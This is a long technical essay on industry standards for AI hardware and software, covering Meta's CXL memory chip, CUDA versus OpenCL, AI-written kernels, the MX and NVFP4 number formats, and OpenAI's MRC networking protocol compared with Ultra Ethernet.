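CXL's main use in 2026 is to add memory to ordinary servers. *Vistara*, by Gholkar, Stojkovic and colleagues, gives the first detailed account of this at the scale of a large internet company. About 40% of Meta's servers run short of memory before any other resource. Meta also had many older memory modules from retired servers, but no CXL product on the market suited them. Most products came with new memory already attached, and many did not support the older type. So Meta designed its own chip, Vistara, to connect the old modules to new servers.

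Each of these servers has 768 gigabytes of new memory and 256 gigabytes of old memory connected through CXL. The old memory costs 13% as much per gigabyte as the new memory, but it has about a tenth of the bandwidth and delays about 60% longer. The operating system therefore moves rarely used data to the old memory and brings it back if programs start using it again. This works because much of the data sits idle. In Meta's advertising service, half of the memory had gone unused for at least 28 minutes.

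One program that benefited was an AI system that recommends content and stores large tables of learned numbers in memory. Meta needed 25% fewer servers to run it. But this system runs on ordinary processors, and CXL has made less progress with accelerators, where large language models mostly run.

Memory makers hope that language models will use CXL for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from a conversation so that the model does not have to reprocess earlier text. The cache can outgrow the accelerator's own memory. *A CXL Memory Rack for Multi-Turn LLM Serving* (2026) proposes keeping it in a rack of CXL memory that many servers can reach, but finds that building such a rack entirely from ordinary DRAM modules would be expensive. Sharing memory also adds software overhead. In November 2026 researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington presented a test in which four servers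 shared one pool of CXL memory. Downing (2026), in *Shared CXL memory pools come with steep software tax*, reported that the overhead could prevent such pools from growing to many servers.

CXL products are also at an early stage. In August 2026 the Chinese chipmaker Montage had only begun pilot production of a CXL 3.2 controller, according to Li's *Montage brings CXL 3.2 memory expansion to AI data centres* (2026). Marvell and Penguin plan to ship samples of a shared-memory server for AI in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell and Penguin Plan Shared-Memory Server Samples for 2027* (2026). In *CXL in Cloud Practice*, Berger, Kumar and colleagues recommend that cloud companies first use CXL to add memory to single servers, then try small shared pools. They expect broad adoption to take a long time, as it did for RDMA.

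### Why CXL did not become the link between accelerators

CXL's founders wanted it to connect accelerators as well as memory. Patel and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *CXL Is Dead In The AI Era*, argue that its reliance on PCI Express made it unsuitable for linking accelerators to each other. A chip's connections generally have to leave at its edges, where space is scarce. On Nvidia's H100 GPU, high-bandwidth memory takes up two of the four sides, so all other connections share the remaining two.

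The H100's PCI Express connection carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, while Nvidia's NVLink carries 450. Sending 45 gigabytes to another GPU would take 0.7 seconds over PCI Express and 0.1 seconds over NVLink. NVLink takes up more of the chip's edge, but Patel and Eliahou Ontiveros estimate that links of its type carry about three times as much data as PCI Express for the same length of edge.

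The difference comes from how the two kinds of link handle errors. PCI Express is designed for very short delays, so it uses only light error correction and can tolerate no more than about one wrong bit in a trillion. Ethernet-style links, including NVLink, can tolerate one in 10,000 because they send extra data that lets the receiver correct mistakes. This allows them to run much faster, but with delays of about 100 nanoseconds instead of 30. The extra delay would slow a processor waiting for a single number from memory, but it matters little to accelerators that exchange large amounts of data in parallel.

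As the market leader, Nvidia also had little reason to adopt an open link, and in 2024 its GPUs did not support CXL. Both CXL and NVLink have since become faster. Introl's *CXL 4.0 Infrastructure Planning Guide* lists 512 gigabytes per second for a full-width CXL 4.0 port and 1,800 gigabytes per second per GPU for fifth-generation NVLink. Nvidia's competitors based UALink on Ethernet-style signalling, UALink's chairman, Kurtis Bowman, told Converge Digest.

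## OpenCL, CUDA and shared number formats

Programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's own software, to write programs for its accelerators. In 2008 Apple, AMD, Intel and Nvidia backed an open alternative called OpenCL. It ran on many more kinds of chip than CUDA, but almost nobody used it to train AI models.

### From a model to a chip

A developer usually writes a model in a framework such as PyTorch, as a series of operations on large tables of numbers. The chip carries out each operation by running a small program, called a kernel, on thousands of circuits at once, each handling a different part of the data. Programmers write kernels in languages such as CUDA C++ or OpenCL C, and a compiler translates them into the chip's instructions.

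Making a kernel fast is much harder than making it run. The programmer has to decide what to keep in the chip's small, fast memory and when to fetch more, and the best choices change with each generation of chip. Most developers therefore rely on libraries of kernels that specialists have tuned.

*cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) introduced Nvidia's library for neural networks. The library made a standard model in Caffe, a popular framework, 36% faster. Developers could train ordinary networks without writing parallel code or retuning their programs for new chips. The same cuDNN code reached 23–35% of the top speed of one Nvidia chip and 30–51% of that of a newer one.

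### How CUDA and OpenCL began

Nvidia unveiled CUDA in 2006 and released the software in 2007, according to BTW Media's *Jensen Huang's long CUDA bet turned the GPU into a computing platform*. Nvidia put CUDA support into ordinary graphics cards so that students and scientists would already own a chip they could program. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this raised costs by 50% when the company's gross margin was 35%, OnMSFT reports. On those figures, the cost of a card that sold for $100 rose from $65 to $97.50, and the gross profit fell from $35 to $2.50.

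Apple had a different reason to make graphics chips programmable. Chris Lattner, a lead engineer on OpenCL at Apple, recalls in Modular's *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 5* that Apple was then a small PC maker and hoped an industry standard would bring it more developers. Apple refined its OpenCL proposal with AMD, IBM, Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia and gave it to the Khronos Group, a consortium that writes graphics standards. Khronos formed a working group in June 2008 and published OpenCL 1.0 that December. Apple released its version in August 2009.

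CUDA and OpenCL were similar languages. In *A Performance Comparison of CUDA and OpenCL*, Karimi, Dickson and Hamze (2010) converted the kernels of a physics simulation from CUDA to OpenCL on an Nvidia card by changing little more than a few keywords. But they had to rewrite the code that set up the card and moved data to it, and make more changes before the kernels would compile with the tools for AMD's ATI cards.

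### Why OpenCL lost in AI

OpenCL was slower than CUDA even on the same chip. Karimi and colleagues found that their OpenCL kernels took 13–63% longer. Perkins (2016) built cltorch, an OpenCL version of Torch, a forerunner of PyTorch, and found that a simple operation ran 33% slower than in CUDA, though the code was almost identical.

The gap was much larger for whole neural networks, which ran three to four times slower in OpenCL. Both versions of Torch turned most of the work into matrix multiplications in the same way, so the libraries that did the multiplying probably caused much of the extra gap. The OpenCL library worked best on large square matrices, but neural networks produced other shapes. Another team sped it up four to five times on AMD chips by processing images in batches. OpenCL also had no equivalent of cuDNN. On one network, the fastest CUDA software in the comparison was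 about 20 times as fast as Perkins's.

Of the explanations for OpenCL's failure, the lack of tuned libraries therefore has the best experimental support. Khronos gave its members a common specification but did not pay anyone to write fast kernels for it. A chipmaker had little reason to fund a library that would also speed up its competitors' chips. *MIOpen* (2019) describes a library of hand-tuned kernels that AMD built for its own chips.

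Lattner puts much of the blame on the committee, though he has an interest in the argument because he now runs Modular, which sells an alternative to CUDA. Apple wanted new features quickly, especially from C++, and he says the pace of consensus "felt glacial." Companies also kept new hardware features secret from the committee until their products had shipped, then made them available through their own OpenCL extensions.

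The dates support only part of this account. Khronos finished the first version of OpenCL in about five months and published three more by the end of 2013, but a C++ kernel language did not enter the core specification until OpenCL 2.2 in 2017. *Khronos Announces OpenCL 3.0* (Smith, 2020) reports that no company had adopted that version three years later. Publishing specifications faster would not have helped much if the committee's members did not adopt them.

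Uneven support hurt OpenCL more. Apple never went beyond OpenCL 1.2 and moved to its own system, Metal. Smith called AMD's OpenCL drivers "a mess" and thought only Intel still had a real interest in the standard. Programmers had to test their code on every maker's hardware. A kernel that needed groups of 512 threads would fail on AMD chips, which typically allowed 256, and some valid code crashed the compilers. One OpenCL version of Caffe relied on AMD's extensions and could not run on Nvidia chips.

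Khronos required chipmakers to pass conformance tests, which *Parallel Programming Models for Heterogeneous Many-Cores* (2020) describes as rigorous and Lattner as weak. Even a good conformance test checks only that a program runs correctly on each chip, so a program tuned for one chip may still be slow on another. Lattner also says that Apple gave Khronos a specification without a complete working implementation, so each company had to write much of its own.

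Several of OpenCL's backers were also developing rivals to it. Nvidia had CUDA and Apple had Metal. In 2015 AMD announced HIP, which lets programmers convert CUDA code to run on AMD chips, according to TechPowerUp. Neil Trevett, an Nvidia vice president, was president of Khronos and chair of the OpenCL working group, according to insideHPC's *Kronos Group Releases OpenCL 3.0* (2020). His positions alone are not evidence that Nvidia held the standard back.

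Nvidia's products are better evidence. Lattner says that Nvidia's version of OpenCL gave programmers no access to Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, and that programs using OpenCL often ran five to ten times slower. His claim that OpenCL support then vanished is overstated, because Nvidia later announced that its drivers conformed to OpenCL 3.0. But the optional features it highlighted did not include access to Tensor Cores. Nvidia could have offered that access through an extension, as Intel (2025) did for the matrix circuits in its chips.

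Nvidia also spent heavily on research and development, which it puts at more than $76.7 billion since its founding. Its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $6.3 billion in the three months to April 2026. Neither figure separates CUDA from chip design. Intel had a larger research budget for most of this period, so money cannot be the whole explanation. Nvidia put its effort into one system that it controlled, and Lattner (2025), in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3*, stresses how closely the company worked with the AI frameworks.

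Timing also helped CUDA. Until 2015 the main frameworks ran only on CUDA, so researchers who took up neural networks bought Nvidia chips, and later researchers wrote software for the chips their colleagues had. By 2026 CUDA had more than 4 million developers, according to a Forbes article quoted in NVIDIA's *2026 Highlights* (2026).

Intel put its weight behind CXL, but Nvidia, though it helped to develop OpenCL, had more to gain from CUDA.

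### What OpenCL 3.0 conceded

Before 2020, a company that wanted only a few features from OpenCL 2.1 had to implement the whole version to comply with the standard, and some chose not to. OpenCL 3.0 required only the features of version 1.2, released in 2011, and made all later additions optional except the C++ kernel language from version 2.2, which Khronos dropped.

Khronos won back its members' compliance by requiring less of them. Chipmakers could now comply with only small changes to their drivers, but programmers could rely only on features from 2011 or earlier. A program that used a later feature had to check whether each chip supported it. If a chip didn't, the programmer had to write a second version of the code or drop support for that chip.

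OpenCL 3.1, released in May 2026, makes some features compulsory again, according to Khronos Group's *OpenCL 3.1 is here*. One lets small groups of threads exchange data directly, which fast AI kernels often do. Speaking for the working group, Ashbaugh (2026) said in *OpenCL* that very little in the new version was truly new and that this was a good thing. Companies now try out features as extensions, and the group adds them to the core once many chips support them.

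This should prevent another version that nobody adopts, but it leaves the standard years behind the hardware. In 2026 the group is still finalising access to matrix circuits, nine years after Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores. Support for the small number formats that AI models use is at an earlier stage. Ashbaugh's open-ended list of expected adopters includes Intel, Arm and Qualcomm but not Nvidia or AMD. OpenCL is more widely used on phones. Adobe's video editor for Android, for example, contains 200,000 lines of OpenCL kernel code.

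### HSA, SYCL and oneAPI

AMD, Arm and several other chipmakers formed the HSA Foundation in 2012 to make it easier for processors and graphics chips to share memory and work. Neither Intel nor Nvidia joined, and the foundation had little influence on AI. Khronos tried to simplify programming with SYCL, which lets a developer write the main program and its kernels together in standard C++. SYCL was originally built on OpenCL 1.2.

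Intel made SYCL the basis of oneAPI and added tuned libraries, which OpenCL had lacked. In 2023 Intel, Arm, Google, Qualcomm, Samsung and others, but not Nvidia, set up the UXL Foundation to develop oneAPI as a shared project. Lattner doubts that oneAPI can unite the industry because he thinks one chipmaker still controls the project in practice.

### Portability through PyTorch and Triton

Most AI developers never had to choose between CUDA and OpenCL, because they worked in frameworks. A developer using PyTorch asks for a matrix multiplication without specifying the chip, and PyTorch calls the right kernel for whichever chip is present, using Nvidia's libraries for Nvidia chips and AMD's for AMD chips. The same model can therefore run on both, although each needs its own kernels. Chipmakers still have to supply fast kernels, but they don't have to persuade model developers to learn a new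 language.

Developers who invent a new operation may need a kernel that no library contains. Triton, a language that Tillet, Kung and Cox introduced in 2019, makes such kernels easier to write. To multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, a programmer can write code for one 128-by-128 tile of the result, and Triton runs it for all 1,024 tiles. The compiler divides the work on each tile among the chip's threads and manages where the data is kept. In CUDA, the programmer does both by hand. Triton code can be compiled for several makers' chips, and PyTorch can generate it automatically.

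A portable compiler can fall behind the hardware just as a standard can. TVM, an earlier open-source compiler, struggled to get full speed from newer chips with Tensor Cores, according to Modular (2025). TVM's core contributors founded a company that Nvidia bought in late 2024.

In 2026 developers can move models between chips fairly easily, but they still have to do some of the work separately for each chip. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose developers published one version in an Nvidia number format and another for Apple's chips. The Apple version had to include its own description of the model because Apple's software did not yet support the design. Kernel languages also vary by chip. *MaxKernel* (2026) lists CUDA and Triton for GPUs, Pallas for Google's TPUs and NKI for Amazon's Trainium.

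Models can also run well on chips from companies other than Nvidia. According to Latent Space's *The Shape of Compute*, Modular and AMD said in 2025 that Modular's software on AMD's MI325 roughly matched Nvidia's H200 on some popular open models. The H200 ran different software, vLLM, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between the chips.

### Kernels written by AI

AI systems can now write and tune kernels, which addresses the problem that hurt OpenCL most. *KForge* (2026) uses one AI agent to write kernels and another to analyse their speed. It produced working kernels for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple chips in six programming models. On an Nvidia B200, it ran an OpenAI model faster than TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own optimised software. It also wrote Triton kernels for an Intel graphics card that had no comparable hand-tuned set. *MaxKernel* reports an average speedup of 1.62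 times on a set of tests for Google's TPUs.

A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of the work. If an operation takes 20% of a model's running time, making it 1.62 times as fast makes the whole model only about 8% faster.

AI agents have also had trouble with the details of particular chips. *FlashInfer-Bench* (January 2026) found that agents' kernels were faster and more often correct in Triton than in CUDA. The agents struggled to use special hardware instructions directly, but the Triton compiler could apply some of these for them. An expert could still write faster kernels in CUDA. Agents also learned to call existing libraries instead of writing their own kernels, which is sensible on an Nvidia chip but does not help a new chipmaker that has no libraries yet.

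AI-written kernels should help Nvidia's competitors more than Nvidia, because those competitors are missing more kernels. But Nvidia can use the same AI tools.

### The MX number formats

In 2023 AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm published the MX formats through the Open Compute Project. These specify how to store a model's numbers in as few as four bits each. The companies had much less to agree on than with OpenCL, because a number format needs no shared compiler or library, and each chipmaker designs its own circuits for it.

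Models commonly store each number in 16 bits. Using fewer bits saves memory and lets a chip do more arithmetic per second, but four bits allow only 16 patterns. In the smallest MX format, MXFP4, these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the same values with a minus sign. To cover a wider range, MXFP4 divides the numbers into blocks of 32 and gives each block a scale. The chip multiplies every value in the block by that scale.

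Each scale takes eight bits, so a block of 32 needs 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number. Nvidia's own format, NVFP4, uses the same four-bit values but gives every 16 numbers a scale. A block then needs 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per number. (NVFP4 also has one scale for each whole table of numbers, which takes up almost no space.)

| Format | Numbers per scale | Permitted scales | Bits per number | Memory for 70 billion numbers |
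|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, a common 16-bit format | No scale | None | 16 | 140 GB |
| MXFP4 | 32 | Powers of two only | 4.25 | 37.2 GB |
| NVFP4 | 16 | Powers of two and values between them | 4.5 | 39.4 GB |

NVFP4 uses its extra quarter of a bit per number for finer scales and smaller blocks, which both improve accuracy. Suppose the largest number in a block is 9. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.5 and store the number exactly, as 6 × 1.5. MXFP4 allows only powers of two as scales, such as 1, 2 and 4, so the closest it can get is 8. A large number also makes small numbers in the same block less accurate. With a scale of 2, any number smaller than 0.5 rounds to zero. This can affect up to 31 other numbers in an MXFP4 block, while a similar loss affects at most 15 in an NVFP4 block.

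### How much more accurate is NVFP4?

Nvidia's researchers reported in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) that models trained consistently better with NVFP4 than with MXFP4. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reported that, when developers convert a finished model, two simple additions to MXFP4 cut its average accuracy gap with NVFP4 from 10% to less than 1%.

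The best way to convert a model also depends on the format. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that in tests on six models, GPTQ, a method that adjusts some numbers to make up for rounding errors in others, raised accuracy by 1.32% with MXFP4 and 0.78% with NVFP4. Mixing the numbers within blocks of 32, which spreads out the unusually large ones, raised accuracy by 1.17% with MXFP4 but lowered it by 0.45% with NVFP4. A test that applies the same method to both formats can therefore favour one of them, so a fair comparison uses the best method for each.

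NVFP4 is accurate enough for developers to publish models in it. *K2-Horizon* reports that accuracy drops by 0.6 percentage points compared with 16-bit numbers for a model with 375 billion parameters, and by 1.1 points for one with 32 billion. These tests used short texts, so they do not show how well the models handle very long ones.

Nvidia continued to support the shared MX standard when it created NVFP4. Its Blackwell chips run both MXFP4 and NVFP4, so a developer who publishes a model in MXFP4 can still use Nvidia hardware. Nvidia loses few customers by supporting MX, and NVFP4 gives developers a reason to prefer its chips. A market leader can thus join a standard and still compete by also offering a better format of its own.

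The risk is that developers will publish models only in Nvidia's NVFP4 format, as they once wrote only for CUDA. But switching number formats is much easier than switching programming languages. A developer can make an MXFP4 version from the same 16-bit original without rewriting the model, though matching NVFP4's accuracy may take extra tuning. Nvidia's competitors can weaken its advantage by supplying good conversion software, which costs far less than replacing CUDA's libraries.

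## Ultra Ethernet and OpenAI's MRC protocol

In May 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Intel and Nvidia published Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol for moving data between accelerators in a scale-out network. OpenAI was already using it to train its largest models. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, in which more than 100 companies had been working on the same problem, had published a much broader specification nearly a year earlier.

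### Why one late transfer can stall a training job

In synchronous pretraining, thousands of GPUs each do part of a calculation, exchange their results and then start the next step together. None can continue until the slowest transfer finishes.

A single training step can involve many millions of transfers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). Suppose one transfer in a million is late. A job with 100,000 transfers per step would have a late transfer in about 10% of its steps, and a job with 5 million would have one in more than 99%. If 100,000 GPUs wait one second for a late transfer, they waste about 28 hours of GPU time.

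Broken links and switches used to cause even more disruption. A single failure often crashed the whole job, and OpenAI had to restart it from a saved copy. At other times, the GPUs waited many seconds while the network computed new routes. Larger clusters have more parts that can fail, and each failure holds up more GPUs.

### The limits of RoCE

Most AI clusters that use an open standard for these transfers use RoCE, which brings InfiniBand's remote direct memory access to Ethernet. RoCE adopted, almost unchanged, InfiniBand's rules for delivering data, which are more than 25 years old.

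A network divides each transfer into small packets. RoCE is designed for packets that arrive in order, so it sends them all along one path. Switches choose that path by applying a fixed formula to the packets' addresses, regardless of how busy each path is. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 16 equally good paths. Two transfers have a 1 in 16 chance of landing on the same path, in which case each gets half the speed. If 16 transfers start at once, the chance that each gets its own path is only about one in 900,000.

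RoCE also recovers slowly from a lost packet. If a sender has sent packets 1 to 100 and packet 10 is lost, it resends all 91 packets from 10 onwards, even if the other 90 arrived.

To avoid losing packets, a switch in a RoCE network can signal its neighbour to pause when it is running out of buffer space. But the neighbour then also holds back traffic bound for other destinations. Engineers at OpenAI and its partners measured this effect on 16 servers, as Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) report in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*. Seven senders overloaded one server while another transfer went to an idle server in the same rack. With RoCE and its usual congestion control, the unrelated transfer slowed by about a quarter.

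InfiniBand's designers kept its rules simple because computation was expensive. Torsten Hoefler and colleagues estimate that computation has since become more than 100,000 times cheaper, while usable bandwidth has grown only 100-fold. A network card, which connects a server to the network, can now do much more work on each packet. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (2023), which Hoefler co-wrote, predicted that a modernised Ethernet would replace RoCE within a decade. He was already helping to write a replacement for RoCE.

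### The Ultra Ethernet Consortium

AMD, Broadcom, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Microsoft began discussing a new Ethernet standard in early 2022. When the group first met in person that September, some participants wanted to standardise an existing variant of RoCE and others wanted to build something new. By January 2023 they had chosen the latter. They announced the Ultra Ethernet Consortium that July, together with Arista, Cisco, Eviden and Meta. By the end of 2024 the consortium had more than 100 member companies and 1,500 participants.

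Oracle later joined the nine founders on the steering committee, according to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium. Nvidia has no seat on the committee, so it cannot vote on the final approval of specifications. *NVIDIA Has Joined the Ultra Ethernet Consortium* (Jander, 2024) reports that Nvidia joined as a general member, a lower level of membership.

Intel Capital's *The Ultra Ethernet Consortium’s Momentum in 2024* noted that equipment vendors still outnumbered future users in the consortium. Those users included Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, two of the national laboratories that had worked on EUV lithography.

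The consortium published version 1.0 of its specification in June 2025. The 562-page document covers network cards, switches, optics and cables, according to Meanor (2025), in *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale*. The specification's biggest change is a new transport protocol, the rules two network cards follow to exchange data reliably.

Ultra Ethernet spreads the packets of one transfer over many paths. Each packet carries a number that switches use to help choose its path, so the sender can change the path by changing the number. Existing Ethernet switches can do this. The receiver accepts packets in any order, and the network can lose some without pausing. Two machines don't need to set up a connection in advance, which saves time and memory in a network with millions of endpoints.

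The specification has three profiles, one for scientific supercomputing and two for AI. It leaves many choices to manufacturers. For example, it suggests several ways to balance traffic between paths but lets companies invent their own. Hoefler and colleagues describe this as a way for suppliers to compete, much as the HBM standard lets each memory maker choose its own manufacturing methods.

Version 1.1 followed on October 12, 2026. Kerner's *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks* (2026) lists support for short links between accelerators and for congestion-control programs that companies can update. Switches can also add up results that GPUs would otherwise combine. The consortium estimates that each machine then sends one gigabyte instead of two to produce a combined result of one gigabyte, according to a Russian trade article, Открытые системы's *Ultra Ethernet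 становится технологией серверных межсоединений* (2026). Some new features may reach existing equipment through software updates, but the main ones need new hardware.

### The Open Compute Project

OpenAI and its partners published MRC through the Open Compute Project (OCP), which Facebook, now Meta, helped found in 2011. Members often build hardware for their own data centres before publishing it, so other companies get a design that already works.

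*OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes Meta's IceCube switch, which uses several of OCP's shared designs and sits in a rack based on an OCP standard. Meta has one version with a Broadcom chip and another with an Nvidia chip. Both run the same Meta software through a common OCP interface, so Meta does not need to write a separate operating system for each chip. Meta is now leading an OCP project with Microsoft and Alibaba to standardise more of the switch.

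### How MRC works

OpenAI and its five partners spent two years developing MRC. It extends RoCE and uses several ideas from Ultra Ethernet, including packet spraying. A network card typically chooses 128 to 256 paths for each connection and sends successive packets along different ones. If a transfer has 1,000 packets and 250 paths, each path carries four packets, so a broken path delays only those four. Under RoCE, a broken path could hold up the whole transfer.

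Packets that take different paths arrive out of order. Each MRC packet therefore carries the memory address where its data belongs, and the receiving network card writes it there immediately. The receiver reports which packets have arrived, so the sender resends only the missing ones. Switches mark packets on busy paths, and the receiver passes this information back to the sender, which then avoids those paths for a while.

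A packet can go missing because a link has failed or because too many machines are sending to the same destination. Changing paths helps only if a link has failed. MRC distinguishes the two cases with packet trimming. When a switch has no room for a packet, it cuts off the data and sends the short header ahead of other traffic. The receiver then requests the packet again. If the header doesn't arrive either, the sender treats the path as failed and stops using it.

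This assumption is sometimes wrong, since random errors can also cause packet loss. The sender therefore tests abandoned paths with small packets called probes and starts using a path again once enough probes have succeeded.

MRC also allowed OpenAI and Microsoft to simplify their switches. In most data centres, switches recalculate routes when a link fails. MRC already avoids failed links, and if the switches also rerouted traffic, they would disturb the way MRC balances it. Switch software also has bugs, and sometimes a switch appears to work but forwards nothing.

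The two companies therefore turned off automatic rerouting. Instead, the sending card uses a standard called SRv6 to write the complete route into the packet's address as a list of switches. Each switch finds its own identifier at the front of the list, removes it, and looks up the next switch in a fixed table. Engineers fill in this table when they install the switch.

With fixed routes, engineers know which links a packet crosses. A monitoring program on every server sends probes along these routes, and together the programs test every link once a millisecond. If probes reach the nearest switch but fail on the way to the next one, the fault must be between the two switches.

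### Two tiers of switches instead of three

MRC also makes it practical to build a large cluster with fewer switches. A switch with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second can have 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second or 512 ports at 100 gigabits per second.

In a conventional network with 64-port switches, each bottom-tier switch uses 32 ports for network cards and 32 for links to the tier above. A group of 32 bottom-tier switches serves 1,024 cards. The top tier can join 64 such groups, so three tiers can connect 65,536 cards. A company with 100,000 GPUs would have to add a fourth tier, accept less bandwidth or build several separate networks.

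Engineers can instead split each card's 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit ports. Each port joins a separate network, called a plane. A bottom-tier switch now has 512 ports and serves 256 cards, and each switch above it can connect to 512 bottom-tier switches. Two tiers can therefore connect 512 × 256 = 131,072 cards. Each card keeps its full speed because it connects to all eight planes.

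In general, switches with k ports reach k²/2 cards in two tiers and k³/4 in three. The table compares complete networks of each design.

| | Three tiers, one plane | Two tiers, eight planes |
|---|---|---|
| Ports per switch | 64 at 800 Gb/s | 512 at 100 Gb/s |
| Network cards | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Switches | 5,120 | 6,144 |
| Switches per 1,000 cards | 78 | 47 |
| Most switches that a packet crosses | 5 | 3 |
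| Share of a bottom-tier switch's upward capacity lost with one link | 3% | 0.4% |

For the same number of cards, the eight-plane network needs three fifths as many switches. It also needs two thirds as many optical parts, because it has two levels of links instead of three.

This design would work badly with ordinary RoCE, because a RoCE transfer follows one path and so could use only one plane and an eighth of the card's speed. MRC spreads each transfer across all eight planes.

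### How MRC performed in production

MRC runs in all of OpenAI's largest supercomputers with Nvidia GB200 chips, including one that Oracle built in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. These networks have millions of links, some of which "flap", or fail briefly and then recover. OpenAI saw several flaps a minute between the two tiers of switches during training, with no measurable effect on the jobs.

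MRC can avoid a failed path within tens of microseconds, while a conventional network may need seconds or tens of seconds. OpenAI therefore gives low priority to repairing links between switches. Technicians also leave links in service while they repair them, because MRC uses a link only when it works.

During a job with 75,000 GPUs, OpenAI had to reboot four upper-tier switches. Araujo and colleagues describe one case in which a switch stopped forwarding packets but still appeared to be running. The failure affected about a quarter of the connections, and the switch dropped around 580,000 packets. Training slowed briefly, then recovered as the connections moved to other paths. An automated system later rebooted the switch, which returned to full service two minutes later. The reboot did not affect training.

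Network failures close to a GPU do more harm because traffic has fewer paths around them. In a 50,000-GPU job, a faulty optical module on a bottom-tier switch made four links repeatedly drop and reconnect for about a minute, three of which led to servers in the job. The job ran about 25% slower during that minute because every GPU had to wait for the affected ones, but it didn't crash. Before MRC, losing a single such link would have ended the job.

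Recovery also takes longer when a card loses one of its ports, since its connections typically need a few seconds to adjust. If the card's optical module fails, all its ports go down together and the connections fail, though Araujo and colleagues say this is rare.

OpenAI and its partners had no cluster of similar size on which to compare MRC with RoCE, so they ran smaller tests. In one, 64 GPUs with AMD network cards passed data around a ring. With one connection per transfer, RoCE generally reached only half the possible speed for large messages. Splitting each transfer among 16 connections helped, but a single MRC connection was still faster. When the engineers deliberately dropped 1% of packets, RoCE became almost unusable and MRC fell to about a third of its intended speed.

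MRC's advantage was smaller in some conditions. For example, when every GPU sent large messages to every other GPU, a loss of 0.1% barely slowed RoCE. The engineers also gave MRC four planes and RoCE only one, because each protocol works best that way, so the tests compare complete network designs rather than the protocols alone. But the test with seven senders and one overloaded server used a single plane for both, and MRC protected the unrelated transfer completely.

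### Which companies' cards run MRC

Three competing companies have made MRC work on their network cards, but the large clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe all use Nvidia's.

| Company | Cards that run MRC | Where Araujo and colleagues report results |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | ConnectX-8 | OpenAI's production clusters |
| AMD | Pollara and Vulcano | A 64-GPU test with Pollara |
| Broadcom | Thor Ultra | A 16-server test |
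| Intel | None listed | None, though Intel helped to write the specification |

NAND Research argued that MRC remained tied to Nvidia in practice because neither AMD nor Broadcom had announced a timeline for compatible products. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026), an August 2026 presentation, has since listed MRC support as a feature of Broadcom's Thor Ultra network card. The switches are already more varied than the network cards, as the cluster that ran the 50,000-GPU job uses both Nvidia and Broadcom switch chips.

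### Why six companies wrote a narrower protocol

AMD, Broadcom, Intel and Microsoft worked on MRC after helping to found the Ultra Ethernet Consortium. Several engineers, including Mark Handley of OpenAI, worked on both specifications.

*The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) argues that an entirely new standard requires new hardware and software, followed by years of effort to make different companies' products work together. MRC's developers wanted something they could deploy sooner, so MRC keeps most of RoCE's software model and builds on existing network card designs.

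MRC also has fewer functions than Ultra Ethernet. OpenAI's training jobs mainly need GPUs to write data into each other's memory, so MRC supports only two kinds of write. Ultra Ethernet also has to serve scientific programs, which need more ways to send messages and match them to the right recipient. A consortium with more than 100 members can't easily leave out a function that some of them need, but OpenAI could design MRC for its own jobs.

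OpenAI could also give up compatibility with older equipment. A card running MRC can't exchange data with one running ordinary RoCE. This matters little in a new training cluster, where one buyer chooses all the cards, but it would complicate upgrading an existing cluster a few servers at a time.

The consortium's work still helped MRC, which uses Ultra Ethernet's main method of congestion control. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's terms, this was a spillover from the consortium to an outside project. The ideas behind MRC therefore took longer to develop than the two years spent on MRC itself.

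Like Ultra Ethernet, MRC leaves many design choices to the manufacturer. Every card must spray packets, but each manufacturer can write its own method of choosing paths. Packet trimming, path probes, fixed source routing and the use of several planes are optional. A card can therefore comply with the specification and still recover from failures more slowly than the cards in OpenAI's clusters.

### A common standard or a large buyer's design?

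OpenAI says shared standards like MRC can help the whole industry build AI systems more efficiently. The way the six companies developed MRC supports this view. OpenAI and Microsoft buy enough equipment to give rival suppliers a reason to implement the same protocol, and could test it on real training jobs before publishing it. Apple, by contrast, gave OpenCL to a committee without a complete working implementation.

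But MRC suits its largest buyers best. The six companies settled the main design before others could use it, and the savings on switches depend on the size of the cluster. Two tiers of ordinary 64-port switches can connect 2,048 network cards, so a company with 2,000 GPUs doesn't need several planes to avoid a third tier. That company could still benefit from packet spraying and faster recovery, which improved performance in the 64-GPU test.

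Nvidia has limited the risk of supporting MRC by offering it as one of several protocols on its Spectrum-X network equipment, alongside its own. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes a multi-plane network that reaches 98% of its theoretical speed and whose delays rise by only 7% when 10% of links between switches fail. Customers can therefore get many of MRC's benefits from Nvidia's own technology, just as they can choose NVFP4 over the shared MX number formats.

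Outside the six companies, Oracle has helped deploy MRC and Arista has added the fixed routing to its switch software. Both were working on clusters for OpenAI or Microsoft, so their involvement is little evidence of demand from other buyers.

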